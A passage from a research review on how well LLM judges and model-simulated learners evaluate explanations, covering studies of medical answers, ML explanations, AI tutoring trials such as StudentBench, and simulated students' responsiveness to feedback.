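The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time on which answer was better overall, and the psychologists 72%. Lay people, recruited separately, agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this agreement was high because developers tune models on lay people's preferences. When they told GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist, its agreement with specialists rose by 4 points and its agreement with lay people fell by 4.

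These differences are based on very few questions. GPT-4's overall figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each comes from 25 questions. If so, the expert role changed the result on one question per group, and the gap between specialists and lay people is four or five questions. The narrower criteria appear to cover about ten questions each, so the difference in accuracy between dietetics (56%) and mental health (80%) could easily be due to chance.

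The written reasons are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer to someone with diabetes did not stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. According to Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 did not flag the serious problems specialists pointed out, and its reasons often repeated details from the answers. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the specialists often preferred a short answer that would not overwhelm a patient.

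Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) reported better results in *CQA-EVAL*. They used 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, each with one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians rated the answers, three per answer, on correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. GPT-4o, using nearly the same codebook, agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as the physicians agreed with each other, and sometimes better.

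Two features of the comparison favour the judge. It measures GPT-4o against the physicians' average, but the physicians only against each other. It also uses Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at 1/3 when there are three possible labels, however often each label is used. If physicians call 90% of answers correct, a judge that calls every answer correct gets a Randolph's kappa of (0.90 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.85, though its Cohen's kappa is 0.

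Most of the answers were good. When physicians rated whole answers for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.92 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.78 for the physicians' answers. Agreement among the physicians was 0.74 on Randolph's measure. High agreement on a set of mostly good answers is weak evidence that a judge would catch the occasional dangerous error.

Both the judge and the physicians had trouble rating risk communication. For whole answers, the physicians' kappa with each other was only 0.24. Bologna and colleagues think this criterion is inherently difficult because raters have to work out what the answer should have mentioned. If an answer recommends a painkiller but doesn't mention kidney disease, every sentence in it can be true, and a rater who doesn't already know about the risk will find nothing in the text to question.

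Style can also distract specialists. The same physicians gave their colleagues' answers 0.78 for correctness when rating them whole, but 0.99 when rating them one sentence at a time. These answers were shorter than the models', and Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters mistook length for content.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found a similar problem when clinicians chose between two answers without knowing which models had written them. Surface features explained slightly more of their choices than differences in safety did, and highly ranked models still made clinically significant errors at substantial rates. A judge that predicted these choices perfectly would reproduce the clinicians' preferences about style. For a judge of medical explanations, it is therefore better to ask specialists to identify errors and omissions than to ask which answer they prefer.

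### Explanations of another model's predictions

Sometimes even a specialist can't tell from the text whether an explanation is right. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of predictions by machine-learning models, such as which customers would leave a phone company. Five standard methods produced the explanations, for example by listing the inputs that contributed most to a prediction. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight criteria while playing a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. (Using a model as a stand-in for the recipient raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

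For comparison, 48 people recruited online rated explanations of a single case. The main analysis used four text explanations, each rated on eight criteria, which gave 32 averages. GPT-5.4's averages correlated with the human ones at 0.69. But much of this correlation may come from differences between the criteria, just as differences between questions can raise a judge's correlation. Across the whole study, GPT-5.4's ratings averaged 5.7 for clarity and 2.9 for actionability, which is how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step. People may also find such explanations clearer than they are useful.

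For individual criteria, the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability. Each was calculated from only four explanations, which can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance about once in 24 tries. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory.

People and GPT-5.4 ranked the four explanations similarly on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning of the model it describes. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.80, although neither could see how the model had reached its predictions. The researchers then tested two of the methods more directly by removing inputs in the order of importance that each explanation gave and measuring how much the model's output changed. Removing the inputs that a faithful explanation ranks highest should change the output a lot. GPT-5.4's faithfulness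 ratings had almost no relationship with the results of this test (a correlation of −0.13).

The ratings did correlate at up to 0.75 with another technical measure, how stable an explanation is when the inputs change slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect a general difference between the two methods, since one tended to be both more stable and more highly rated.

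GPT-5.4 may have based its ratings on the methods' reputations. The prompt named the method behind each explanation, and the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. A model whose training data described one method as more faithful than another could give such ratings without examining the explanation. Hiding the method's name would help test this, though the explanation's format would often still reveal the method.

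### When the judge does not know the answer

GPT-5.4 could not have rated faithfulness well, however capable it was, because its prompt lacked the necessary evidence. In other cases the judge has the evidence but couldn't have found the answer alone. It may still be able to check an explanation, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, someone who doesn't know whether 8,051 is prime can do a single multiplication to check the explanation that it equals 83 × 97 and so isn't prime.

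An answer key can also help. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), 12 people with a background in software engineering rated 24 explanations of why a program had failed. They saw a short description of the true cause, so they didn't have to find the bug. Three inexpensive models judged the same explanations. The table shows the models' average agreement with individual raters, and the agreement a judge would reach by passing every explanation.

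| Criterion | Three judges, average | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86% | 91% |
| Explains the chain of causes clearly | 74% | 78% |
| Gives actionable next steps | 88% | 90% |
| Is brief | 58% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable proxy for people on the first three criteria. But the judges did no better than a judge that passes every explanation, because the raters passed most of them. The sample would need many more wrong diagnoses to show that a judge can recognise one.

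Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the scores are informative. Models tried to fix the bugs using explanations of varying quality. In one set of attempts, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 89% of the time with explanations in the top quarter by score and 34% with those in the bottom quarter, compared with 50% without an explanation. Some of this gap may not reflect the judge's ability to assess explanations, because easier bugs are probably easier both to explain and to fix, and the same model wrote the explanations, judged them and attempted the repairs.

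An answer key can show that an explanation reaches the right conclusion, but the reasoning may still be wrong. For example, a student who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, by a method that fails for almost every other fraction. Omissions are even harder to catch with a key, unless it lists everything the explanation should contain. A judge that can't check the content can still rate clarity and plausibility, but Feustel and colleagues' raters preferred the less accurate answers on those criteria.

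Research proposals are particularly hard to judge because they have to explain why a project is worth doing before anyone knows how it will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. The gap between its score and the human estimate is too large to be easily explained by luck.

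*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, by Sarah Wang (November 2026), reports a rerun in which newer models did no better. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below 50% could come from guessing rather than a systematic preference for worse proposals. The estimate for humans also allows for reasonable disagreement about which proposal is better. But a lab that used any of these models to choose between proposals would have little reason to expect better choices than from a coin toss, however convincing the model's reasons sounded.

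## Ratings compared with what people learned

Finding out whether a highly rated explanation helps people learn requires giving it to people and testing them afterwards, which few researchers do. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring by language models. In 76 of them, the evidence covered at least the quality of the teaching. Only 10 measured learning in people, and only one met the review's standard for showing that the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the studies had other aims, so these counts are not failure rates. Still, only a few experiments bear on whether ratings predict learning, and most of those set out to answer a different question.

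### A trial with faulty circuits

The trial by Ai and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, because LLM judges scored the explanations before people studied them. Participants had to find a fault in an electrical circuit. Batteries supply lightbulbs through a series of gates, and a gate passes on current only if it receives current from every cable leading into it. One gate is broken, so a bulb that should be on is off. Connecting an extra battery at one point bypasses the gates before it. If the bulb then comes on, the fault is among the bypassed gates; otherwise it is further along. Participants chose only where to connect the battery first. The best choice splits the suspect gates into two equal groups, since either result then rules out half of them.

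The score for a test was the information it would provide on average, in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here p is the share of suspect gates in the smaller group. With eight suspects in a row, a test in the middle scores 1, a test that splits them two and six scores 0.81, and one that splits them one and seven scores 0.54. Where no even split was possible, the researchers rescaled the scores so the best available test still scored 1. This scoring is generous, because someone who always tested next to the end of such a row would get more than half the credit. That makes it harder to distinguish people who learned the strategy from people who only partly learned it.

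A logic-learning program worked out the strategy from example circuits and expressed it as five short computer programs. Two coding models translated these into plain English. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then combined the translations into an explanation for people without a technical background. Both reasoning models scored the explanations, as did o3-mini, which had written none of them. The judges' instructions mentioned clarity and concision, but also depth, creativity and level of detail. The judges also saw a short explanation by a human expert for reference.

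The judges generally scored this pipeline's explanations above those that a reasoning model wrote without help from the coding models. They also scored the pipeline's explanations above hand-written templates from the researchers' earlier experiments on two other tasks, playing a game and discovering a sorting algorithm. Those templates had taught people successfully, but the judges rated them as inaccessible and of little educational value. No learner studied the pipeline's versions for those two tasks, so the judges' ranking may still be correct.

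Ai and colleagues read the top-scoring quarter of the explanations and chose one for each of the three lessons in the trial, rather than relying on the scores alone. For one lesson, they passed over other high-scoring explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit, which they considered a critical error. The judges had scored these explanations highly despite being given a correct reference answer.

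The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took unusually long. Of the remaining 144, 40 taught themselves from the exercises, 62 also got the pipeline's explanations, and 42 got the short expert ones. Everyone received feedback on the exercises, and both groups with explanations saw extra highlights in theirs. All participants then solved 15 problems, five each with circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. In the preregistered tests, the researchers found no effect of group on performance with circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41).

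The explanations may still have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect. With groups of 62 and 40, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.57 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a short text. The expert explanations also showed no overall benefit, so the trial gives no reason to think that the judges missed a flaw in the pipeline's explanations that an expert would have avoided.

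The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of explanation comes from exploratory subgroup analyses. Ai and colleagues divided participants by their performance on the first problem. Among the 56 who started well, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than those who taught themselves (by 1.08 standard deviations) and those with the pipeline's explanations (by 0.97). The pipeline's explanations gave this subgroup no detectable advantage over self-teaching. The subgroup result is compatible with the overall one, because if expert explanations helped only people who started well, the average effect across all participants would be about 0.42 standard deviations, which a trial of this size would often miss.

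This is still weak evidence. If the 56 people were spread over the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, about 16 had expert explanations and 16 taught themselves, so the 95% confidence interval for the effect of 1.08 runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.8. With lists, the benefit appeared among good starters who spent longer reading, but with pipes it appeared among good starters who read quickly, and only on the difficult problems. There is no obvious reason why short explanations would favour slow readers in one task and fast readers in the other, and searching through many subgroups often turns up patterns like this by chance.

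The trial by Ai and colleagues supports the claim that a high score from these judges does not guarantee a noticeable benefit, but not their broader conclusion that there is a systematic gap between LLM ratings and human learning. Testing whether scores predict learning would require giving people both high-scoring and low-scoring explanations of the same task, and these learners saw only explanations that had passed the selection. The paper also does not report how the judges would have scored the expert explanations, which they saw only as reference answers. The judges preferred the pipeline's explanations to templates, while the comparison in learners was between the pipeline's explanations and expert ones. All three judges also date from early 2025 and are much weaker than the models available in late 2026.

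The proposed reason for the gap is still plausible. The expert explanations were brief and stated the main decision rule, while the pipeline's were well structured but wordy. The judges were not instructed to weigh the length of an explanation against the difficulty of the task. In the fractions example, tutor A could add two paragraphs about least common multiples to the worked solution and gain marks for depth and detail. A student who only needed to see why the denominators have to match would then have to read more without learning more. A stronger judge might also reward the longer reply, because it would be following the same instructions.

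### What recipients thought they had learned

People who receive an explanation know things that an outside judge doesn't, such as where they got lost, so their ratings might predict learning better. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, collected both ratings and test scores. Participants chatted for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, about the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes or the human sleep cycle. Some participants used a version prompted only to explain the topic, while others used one with a detailed prompt to keep checking what they understood and adapt its explanations. After exclusions, 277 people remained.

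Participants rated their own understanding before and after the chat. They took the test only after the chat, so that its questions would not teach them anything in advance. The test had 14 statements to accept or reject and five multiple-choice questions about applying the knowledge.

| | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model checked and adapted, rated by participants (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
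| Self-rated understanding before (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Self-rated understanding after (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Statements judged correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |

With the detailed prompt, the model asked more questions, tested prior knowledge more often and gave replies that were a third shorter. Participants rated it about two thirds of a standard deviation higher on how well it checked and adapted, but their test scores hardly differed from the other group's. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference on the 14 statements runs from about −4 to +3 percentage points, so the detailed prompt is unlikely to have raised scores by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. This null result is more informative than the circuit trial's, because the groups were larger and the ratings and the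 test concerned the same dialogues.

The gap in ratings was largest for black holes (4.2 against 3.6), but people with the detailed prompt scored slightly lower on both parts of that test. Participants also felt they understood Quarto best and black holes worst, yet their multiple-choice scores were lowest for Quarto and highest for black holes. The Quarto questions may have been harder, which would explain some of this mismatch.

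Fichtel and colleagues still see signs that the detailed prompt helped some people, because that group had more very high and very low scores. But the standard deviation of the scores with the detailed prompt was only slightly larger for the statements (16.6 against 15.6 points) and was smaller for the multiple-choice questions (21.9 against 23.8). They also found that people scored somewhat higher when the model explained more (a Kendall's tau of 0.17, or about 58% of pairs in the expected order) and when they explained more themselves (0.16). These correlations may partly reflect differences between participants, since someone who already knows about sleep can explain more and will also do better on the test.

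Participants who were more motivated beforehand gave the model higher ratings for checking and adapting (tau = 0.19). A recipient's rating therefore reflects the recipient as well as the explanation.

Self-rated understanding rose by 1.3 points out of 5 with either prompt. It is unclear how much of this rise was real, because there was no test beforehand and no group that went without a chat. Guessing alone would get half of the statements right. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) leaves the same uncertainty. In that study, 128 people looked at charts meant to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Adding a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol raised their perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust in the AI system by 0.26 points. Perceived understanding rose most among people who had seen the fewest such charts. They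 may have had the most to learn, but they were also the least able to tell whether they had learned it. The experiment measured only perceptions, so it can't show whether they learned more or only thought they had.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure what people actually understand from explanations. In the study, 200 lay people learned how a program predicts someone's income. They first made their own predictions for ten cases, which measured their intuition. They then studied other cases with explanations, and finally tried to predict the program's output for the original ten. In one condition, participants read a static report that listed every available explanation. In the other, they picked questions from a menu and saw only the answers to those. The participants who picked questions were significantly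 better at predicting the program's output in the final test (p < 0.004).

An LLM judge comparing the materials in that experiment would probably have had no reason to rate the dialogue higher. The report contained everything the dialogue could offer, so it would score at least as well for accuracy or completeness. The dialogue's advantage came from how people used the material, so a judge could have anticipated it only by predicting that readers would take in less from a full report than from answers they had asked for.

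Interest is also a poor guide to test results. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), about 400 people practised with one of four kinds of feedback, ranging from just the correct answer to Socratic tutoring by a language model. Their interest in the topic correlated at 0.07 to 0.16 with their scores on three sets of test questions, while the number of practice problems they solved correctly correlated at 0.44 to 0.58. Part of the second correlation presumably arises because people who were already good at the material did better both in practice and on the test. But practice answers were still a much better guide than interest to which participants had learned the material.

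### Tutors that experts could tell apart

The studies above had either few learners or few explanations. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) had many of both. Its 2,383 participants were preparing for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school. Each took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems in pairs, without knowing which model had written them. These raters were people, but LLM judges are usually meant to reproduce such ratings.

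The experts favoured Anthropic's models, especially the Opus models, and the confidence intervals of the ratings did not overlap for most pairs of tutors. On the mathematical part of the exam, students less often disputed the answers of tutors whose examples the experts rated more accurate (rank correlation 0.90).

Students' learning gains differed much less between tutors. Students improved by 12 to 16 percentage points with each AI tutor, compared with 8 points in the group that watched videos. Gains did not differ significantly among the 12 AI tutors that taught both parts of the exam (p = 0.755, after a correction for multiple tests).

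The study also used simple text rules to score the transcripts for six teaching patterns, such as requests for an explanation and questions that check the student's reasoning. The table gives the share of sessions that contained a pattern, averaged over the six patterns, next to the average learning gain.

| Tutor | Teaching patterns | Learning gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 |
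| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87% | 16.0 |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 86% | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82% | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68% | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 |
| No tutoring | | 7.8 |

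Across the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.01. Opus 5 comes first for teaching patterns and tenth for learning gains. Human tutors used the patterns least, but their students gained more than those of nine of the AI tutors. (The comparison with people is loose, because they spoke to their students while the AI tutors typed.)

Expert ratings and teaching patterns may still be related to learning, because the tutors' average gains are too noisy to rule it out. Each average rests on about 160 sessions and has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If all 12 tutors taught equally well, chance alone would spread their averages with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the actual figure is 1.3. Only about a fifth of the variation in the averages therefore seems to come from real differences between tutors. Even a perfect judge would correlate with these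 averages at only about 0.4, according to the formula for the ceiling on a judge's agreement with noisy ratings, which applies equally to noisy test results. The study shows that tutors can differ a lot in expert ratings while differing little in how much their students learn in an hour, but it can't show whether the better-rated tutors teach slightly better.

An hour with an AI tutor raised scores by 6 points more than watching videos did, or about 0.38 standard deviations. A trial with groups of 62 and 40, as in the circuit study, would fail to detect an effect of that size more than half the time.

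One reason for the small differences may be that students did much of the work themselves. In the mathematical sessions, every ten additional practice problems a student solved correctly were associated with 5.6 more points of improvement, after adjusting for the starting score, the tutor and the version of the test. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies, which were associated with more messages from students and more correct practice, helped some low-rated tutors keep up with the others. They call this analysis exploratory, and the link between practice and improvement may arise partly because students who learn quickly solve more problems. The study had no group that practised alone, so the tutors' explanations may account for only part of the gain over the videos.

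More detailed instructions for the tutor had no consistent effect on learning either. In TutorMoments, a detailed prompt had greatly raised the models' scores for challenging students. Northcutt and colleagues also tried detailed prompts, which told tutors to let students attempt a problem before giving hints and to ask them for explanations. In a pilot, students gained 8.9 points with the detailed prompts and 14.3 with minimal ones. With two later models, students gained more with the detailed prompts; for Opus 5, they gained 18.8 points, compared with 15.3 with minimal ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the later comparison was between groups studied at different times. A prompt can evidently change a tutor's rubric scores greatly without producing a change in learning that a study like this can detect.

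### Predicting outcomes from a transcript

Ratings of a tutor average over many sessions, but a judge of single dialogues would have to predict how much one student gained, which tests measure poorly. On two tests of 27 questions each, chance alone would produce more than half of the variation in the gains that Northcutt and colleagues observed. Even if a judge knew exactly how much each student had learned, its ratings would correlate with the measured gains at only about 0.6. The researchers have released their data, so others could compare an LLM judge's ratings of the sessions with the gains. A correlation of 0.3 would be a good result, since it is about half of the maximum possible.

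Some work suggests that transcripts contain useful information about outcomes. *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) found that models had great difficulty predicting what a tutor would do next. They were better at predicting student outcomes, and labels for the tutor's moves improved those predictions.

However, predicting an outcome is easier than judging an explanation. If a student answers every question in the dialogue correctly, a model can safely predict a good result without considering the tutor. That student might have done just as well without the explanation. A model that predicts final scores well may be recognising strong students, in which case it would give high marks to any tutor who taught them.

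Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, studied 203 students in a university course on AI who had received 14,637 responses from language models. A five-level scale, validated against human annotations, measured how directly each response helped the student complete the task. The scale added little to predictions of results on three later exams beyond what the students' prior achievement and behavior in the dialogues already predicted. But it had little chance to do so, because more than 95% of the responses fell into just two categories, "Explaining" and "Solving".

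In other research, the outcome is itself an opinion. In *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations*, for example, language models predicted annotators' labels with some success. An annotator who reads "Thanks, that makes sense now!" has good reason to mark the explanation as successful, but a student might write the same thing after reading tutor D's story about the marbles.

### How well people judge understanding

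If experienced teachers could reliably tell what a student had understood, agreement with them would be nearly as good as testing the student. For decades, researchers have correlated teachers' judgments of their students' abilities with scores on achievement tests. A meta-analysis by Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller (2012) found an average correlation of 0.63, and Kaufmann, in *Teachers’ judgment accuracy*, has since updated the earlier meta-analyses with newer data. If the judgments and scores follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.63 means that a teacher puts two randomly chosen students in the right order about 72% of the time. Teachers do much worse on what they cannot see in a student's work, such as anxiety about achievement, where their judgments correlated with students' own reports at only 0.21 on average.

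Teachers usually make these judgments about students they know well, and they are judging general ability. A teacher who remembers who is good at mathematics can reach a high correlation without noticing what anyone learned this week. To judge whether one explanation worked, a rater has to estimate what changed in a student's understanding, often without having met the student.

Tutors working with one student also have trouble noticing such changes. Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004) found that tutors overestimated how much their students understood correctly and underestimated how much they misunderstood. When 21 teachers and 25 university students tutored people about the circulatory system, the teachers were better at telling who knew a lot and who knew little, so experience helps tutors judge at least a student's overall level.

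Overlooking misunderstandings is a serious problem for anyone who rates explanations. Suppose a tutor shows a student how to convert 1/2 and 1/3 to sixths. The student nods and says that the bottom numbers have to match, but thinks this rule applies only to halves and thirds. A tutor who hears this correct statement will assume the explanation worked.

Research on tutoring has found that students' answers to questions like "Do you understand?" are very misleading. An LLM judge that takes such answers in a transcript at face value will be misled, just as a tutor would be.

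How much does agreement with such experts reveal about a judge? Suppose a judge's ratings of students' understanding correlate at 0.80 with those of teachers, whose own ratings correlate at 0.63 with a test. Put all three on a standard scale. The judge's ratings then consist of a part that follows the teachers, with weight 0.80, and a remainder unrelated to the teachers' ratings, with weight √(1 − 0.80²) = 0.60. The test scores split in the same way, with weights of 0.63 and √(1 − 0.63²) = 0.78. The correlation between the judge and the test is therefore

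$$r = 0.80 \times 0.63 + 0.60 \times 0.78 \times c$$

where c is the correlation between the two remainders. It can take any value from −1 to 1, so r can be anything from 0.04 to 0.97.

If the judge's ratings differ from the teachers' at random, c is 0 and r is 0.50, so the judge is somewhat less accurate than the teachers. If they differ because the judge detects misunderstandings that the teachers overlook, c is positive and the judge can be much more accurate than the teachers. If they differ because the judge gives extra credit for fluent answers, c may be negative and the judge could be nearly useless. All three judges agree with the teachers equally well, so a researcher needs students' test scores to tell them apart.

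## Replacing the recipient with a model

Researchers can test an explanation on a simulated recipient, a model that plays the person being taught, instead of asking a model to rate the explanation. The simulated recipient attempts some problems, reads the explanation or talks with the explainer, and then attempts new problems. The explanation's score is how much the recipient improves. Unlike in an experiment with people, researchers can test the same recipient from the same starting point with one explanation, with another and with none, hundreds of times each.

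The score is evidence about people only if the model lacks the knowledge they lack, misunderstands in the same places, and gains from the same help. In the fractions example, B is better than A only for a class where over half the students can compare fractions. B would score higher in a simulated class where everyone can compare them, even if few of the real students could. If the model can already add fractions, it will score close to 100% before it reads anything, so no reply can raise its score much.

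It is also unclear what should count as learning in a model that is not being trained, since it has only the text in its context to draw on from the lesson. The model can copy from the explanation if it stays in context during the test, but removing it puts the model back where it started. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) removes the tutor's words before the test but keeps what the simulated student wrote.

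### Classifying irises

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, had people and models rate explanations and use them to decide from four measurements whether an iris belonged to the species versicolor or virginica. One kind of explanation, made with a method called LIME, listed how much each measurement had counted towards either species in a machine-learning model's prediction. Another kind showed similar flowers. A third condition gave no explanation. The study included 38 people, mostly researchers and students, and 38 runs each of GPT-4o and Mistral-7.2B, a small open model.

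The ratings looked fairly reassuring. People and both models clearly distinguished between having an explanation and having none. GPT-4o's ratings of LIME explanations did not differ significantly from people's on any of five statements, such as one about whether the explanation was complete, but its ratings differed on all five when there was no explanation.

The models' performance on the task was much less like people's. The type of explanation, including none, accounted for about 10% of the variation in people's accuracy, 69% in Mistral's and 2% in GPT-4o's, as calculated from the paper's test statistics. Mistral's figure is high partly because 38 runs of one model vary less than 38 people do. The effect on accuracy was significant for people and Mistral but not for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's F statistic was 1.00, which is what 113 identical scores and one different score would produce, so it probably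 did equally well in nearly every run, with or without an explanation. Without an explanation, the accuracy of people, GPT-4o and Mistral all differed significantly from one another.

Prior knowledge may have contributed to this. The iris measurements are among the most common teaching examples in machine learning, and GPT-4o may have learned them in training. But both GPT-4o and the human participants also saw a table of average measurements for each species. In the paper's example, the flower's petals are 5.6 cm long and 1.8 cm wide. The averages are 5.6 and 2.0 for virginica and 4.3 and 1.3 for versicolor, so comparing the numbers is enough to identify the flower as virginica. GPT-4o may have used the table better. People may also have taken the instruction to rely solely on the explanation more literally, which would have left them guessing when they got no explanation. Wang and colleagues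 did not test these possibilities. Changing the species' names and rescaling the measurements would make memorised data useless, and removing the averages would show how much the table helped.

A recipient that does equally well with any explanation or none cannot be used to rank explanations. The weaker model, Mistral, was not a good substitute for people either, because its accuracy differed significantly between LIME and the similar flowers, while people's did not.

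### Well-rated narratives

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether highly rated explanations help a model make decisions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made all 2,730 judgments, and no people took part. A program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and a method called SHAP listed how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction. The two models turned these lists into short narratives. In an earlier study, narratives of this type had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence. The two models then did five tasks with and without the narratives.

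| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the prediction's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a narrative about another week as a control (45.8%) | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect the prediction | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable prediction | 95.0% | 98.3% |
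| Recognise an unreliable prediction, made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, though the experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The models were also unlikely to benefit much, because they already had the SHAP values that the narratives put into words, and GPT-4o can read a list of SHAP values far more easily than most householders can. The experiments don't show whether the narratives help the people they are meant for, who can't read such lists.

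The narratives did affect the models' confidence. On the second task, it rose from 3.81 out of 5 to 3.95 with the right narrative. It rose to 3.90 with a narrative about a different week, but that increase just missed statistical significance.

The clearest result came from the last task, in which the researchers corrupted the data by making consumption look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. With a narrative, the models recognised only half as many of the resulting bad predictions as they did without one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that narratives reduce the ability to flag unreliable predictions. But the models also accepted more of the good predictions when they had narratives. Their d′, a standard measure of how well someone separates two categories regardless of any bias toward one of them, was about 1.12 without narratives and 1.09 with them. The narratives therefore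 seem to have made the models more likely to accept any prediction, rather than worse at telling good ones from bad. This would still be harmful wherever bad predictions have serious consequences. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect could be larger in people, but nobody has yet tested this.

### Students who know too much

Neither of these studies tried to make the models ignorant. Researchers who want a simulated student usually prompt a model to play one, which works poorly. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models write each of the student's turns in real online chats between tutors and middle-school students. When the real student had made a mistake, prompted models made the same mistake 1% to 3% of the time, and small models fine-tuned on other chats did so 5% to 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached only 19% even when it was given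 a summary of the dialogue it was imitating. Prompted models mostly gave correct answers, and they were wordier than the students, who wrote about four words per turn.

These percentages understate the models' usefulness for judging explanations. Nobody could predict a student's every mistake, and comparing explanations requires only a simulated class with a realistic mix of mistakes. But a simulated class that mostly answers correctly lacks that mix, and more information about the students may not fix this. In *From Learner Behavior to Reusable Skills for Effective and Efficient Learner Simulation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had each learner's complete history and predicted outcomes with 61% accuracy, but it scored only 29 for the fidelity of its final answers.

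A simulated student should also respond to help in the way a real one would. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this with mistakes such as adding the numerators and denominators in 1/2 + 1/4. A model played a student who had given the wrong answer, and then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception, for instance by mentioning a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception, and generic feedback only said that the answer was wrong. The researchers measured how selectively the student responded:

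$$\text{selective flip score} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

F is the share of cases in which the student switches to the correct answer after targeted (T), misaligned (M) or generic (G) feedback. A student that switches only after targeted feedback scores close to 1, and one that switches equally often after all three kinds scores 0. The table shows results for four of the seven models on arithmetic problems.

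| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

Generic feedback is essentially tutor C's "try again". With GPT-OSS-120B as the recipient, C would score 93% and a tutor who addressed the misconception 96%, so the test would barely separate the worst tutor from a good one. This may also explain why simulated students in *MisconceptDialogue* recovered about as often when their tutors were wrong about their misconception as when they were right.

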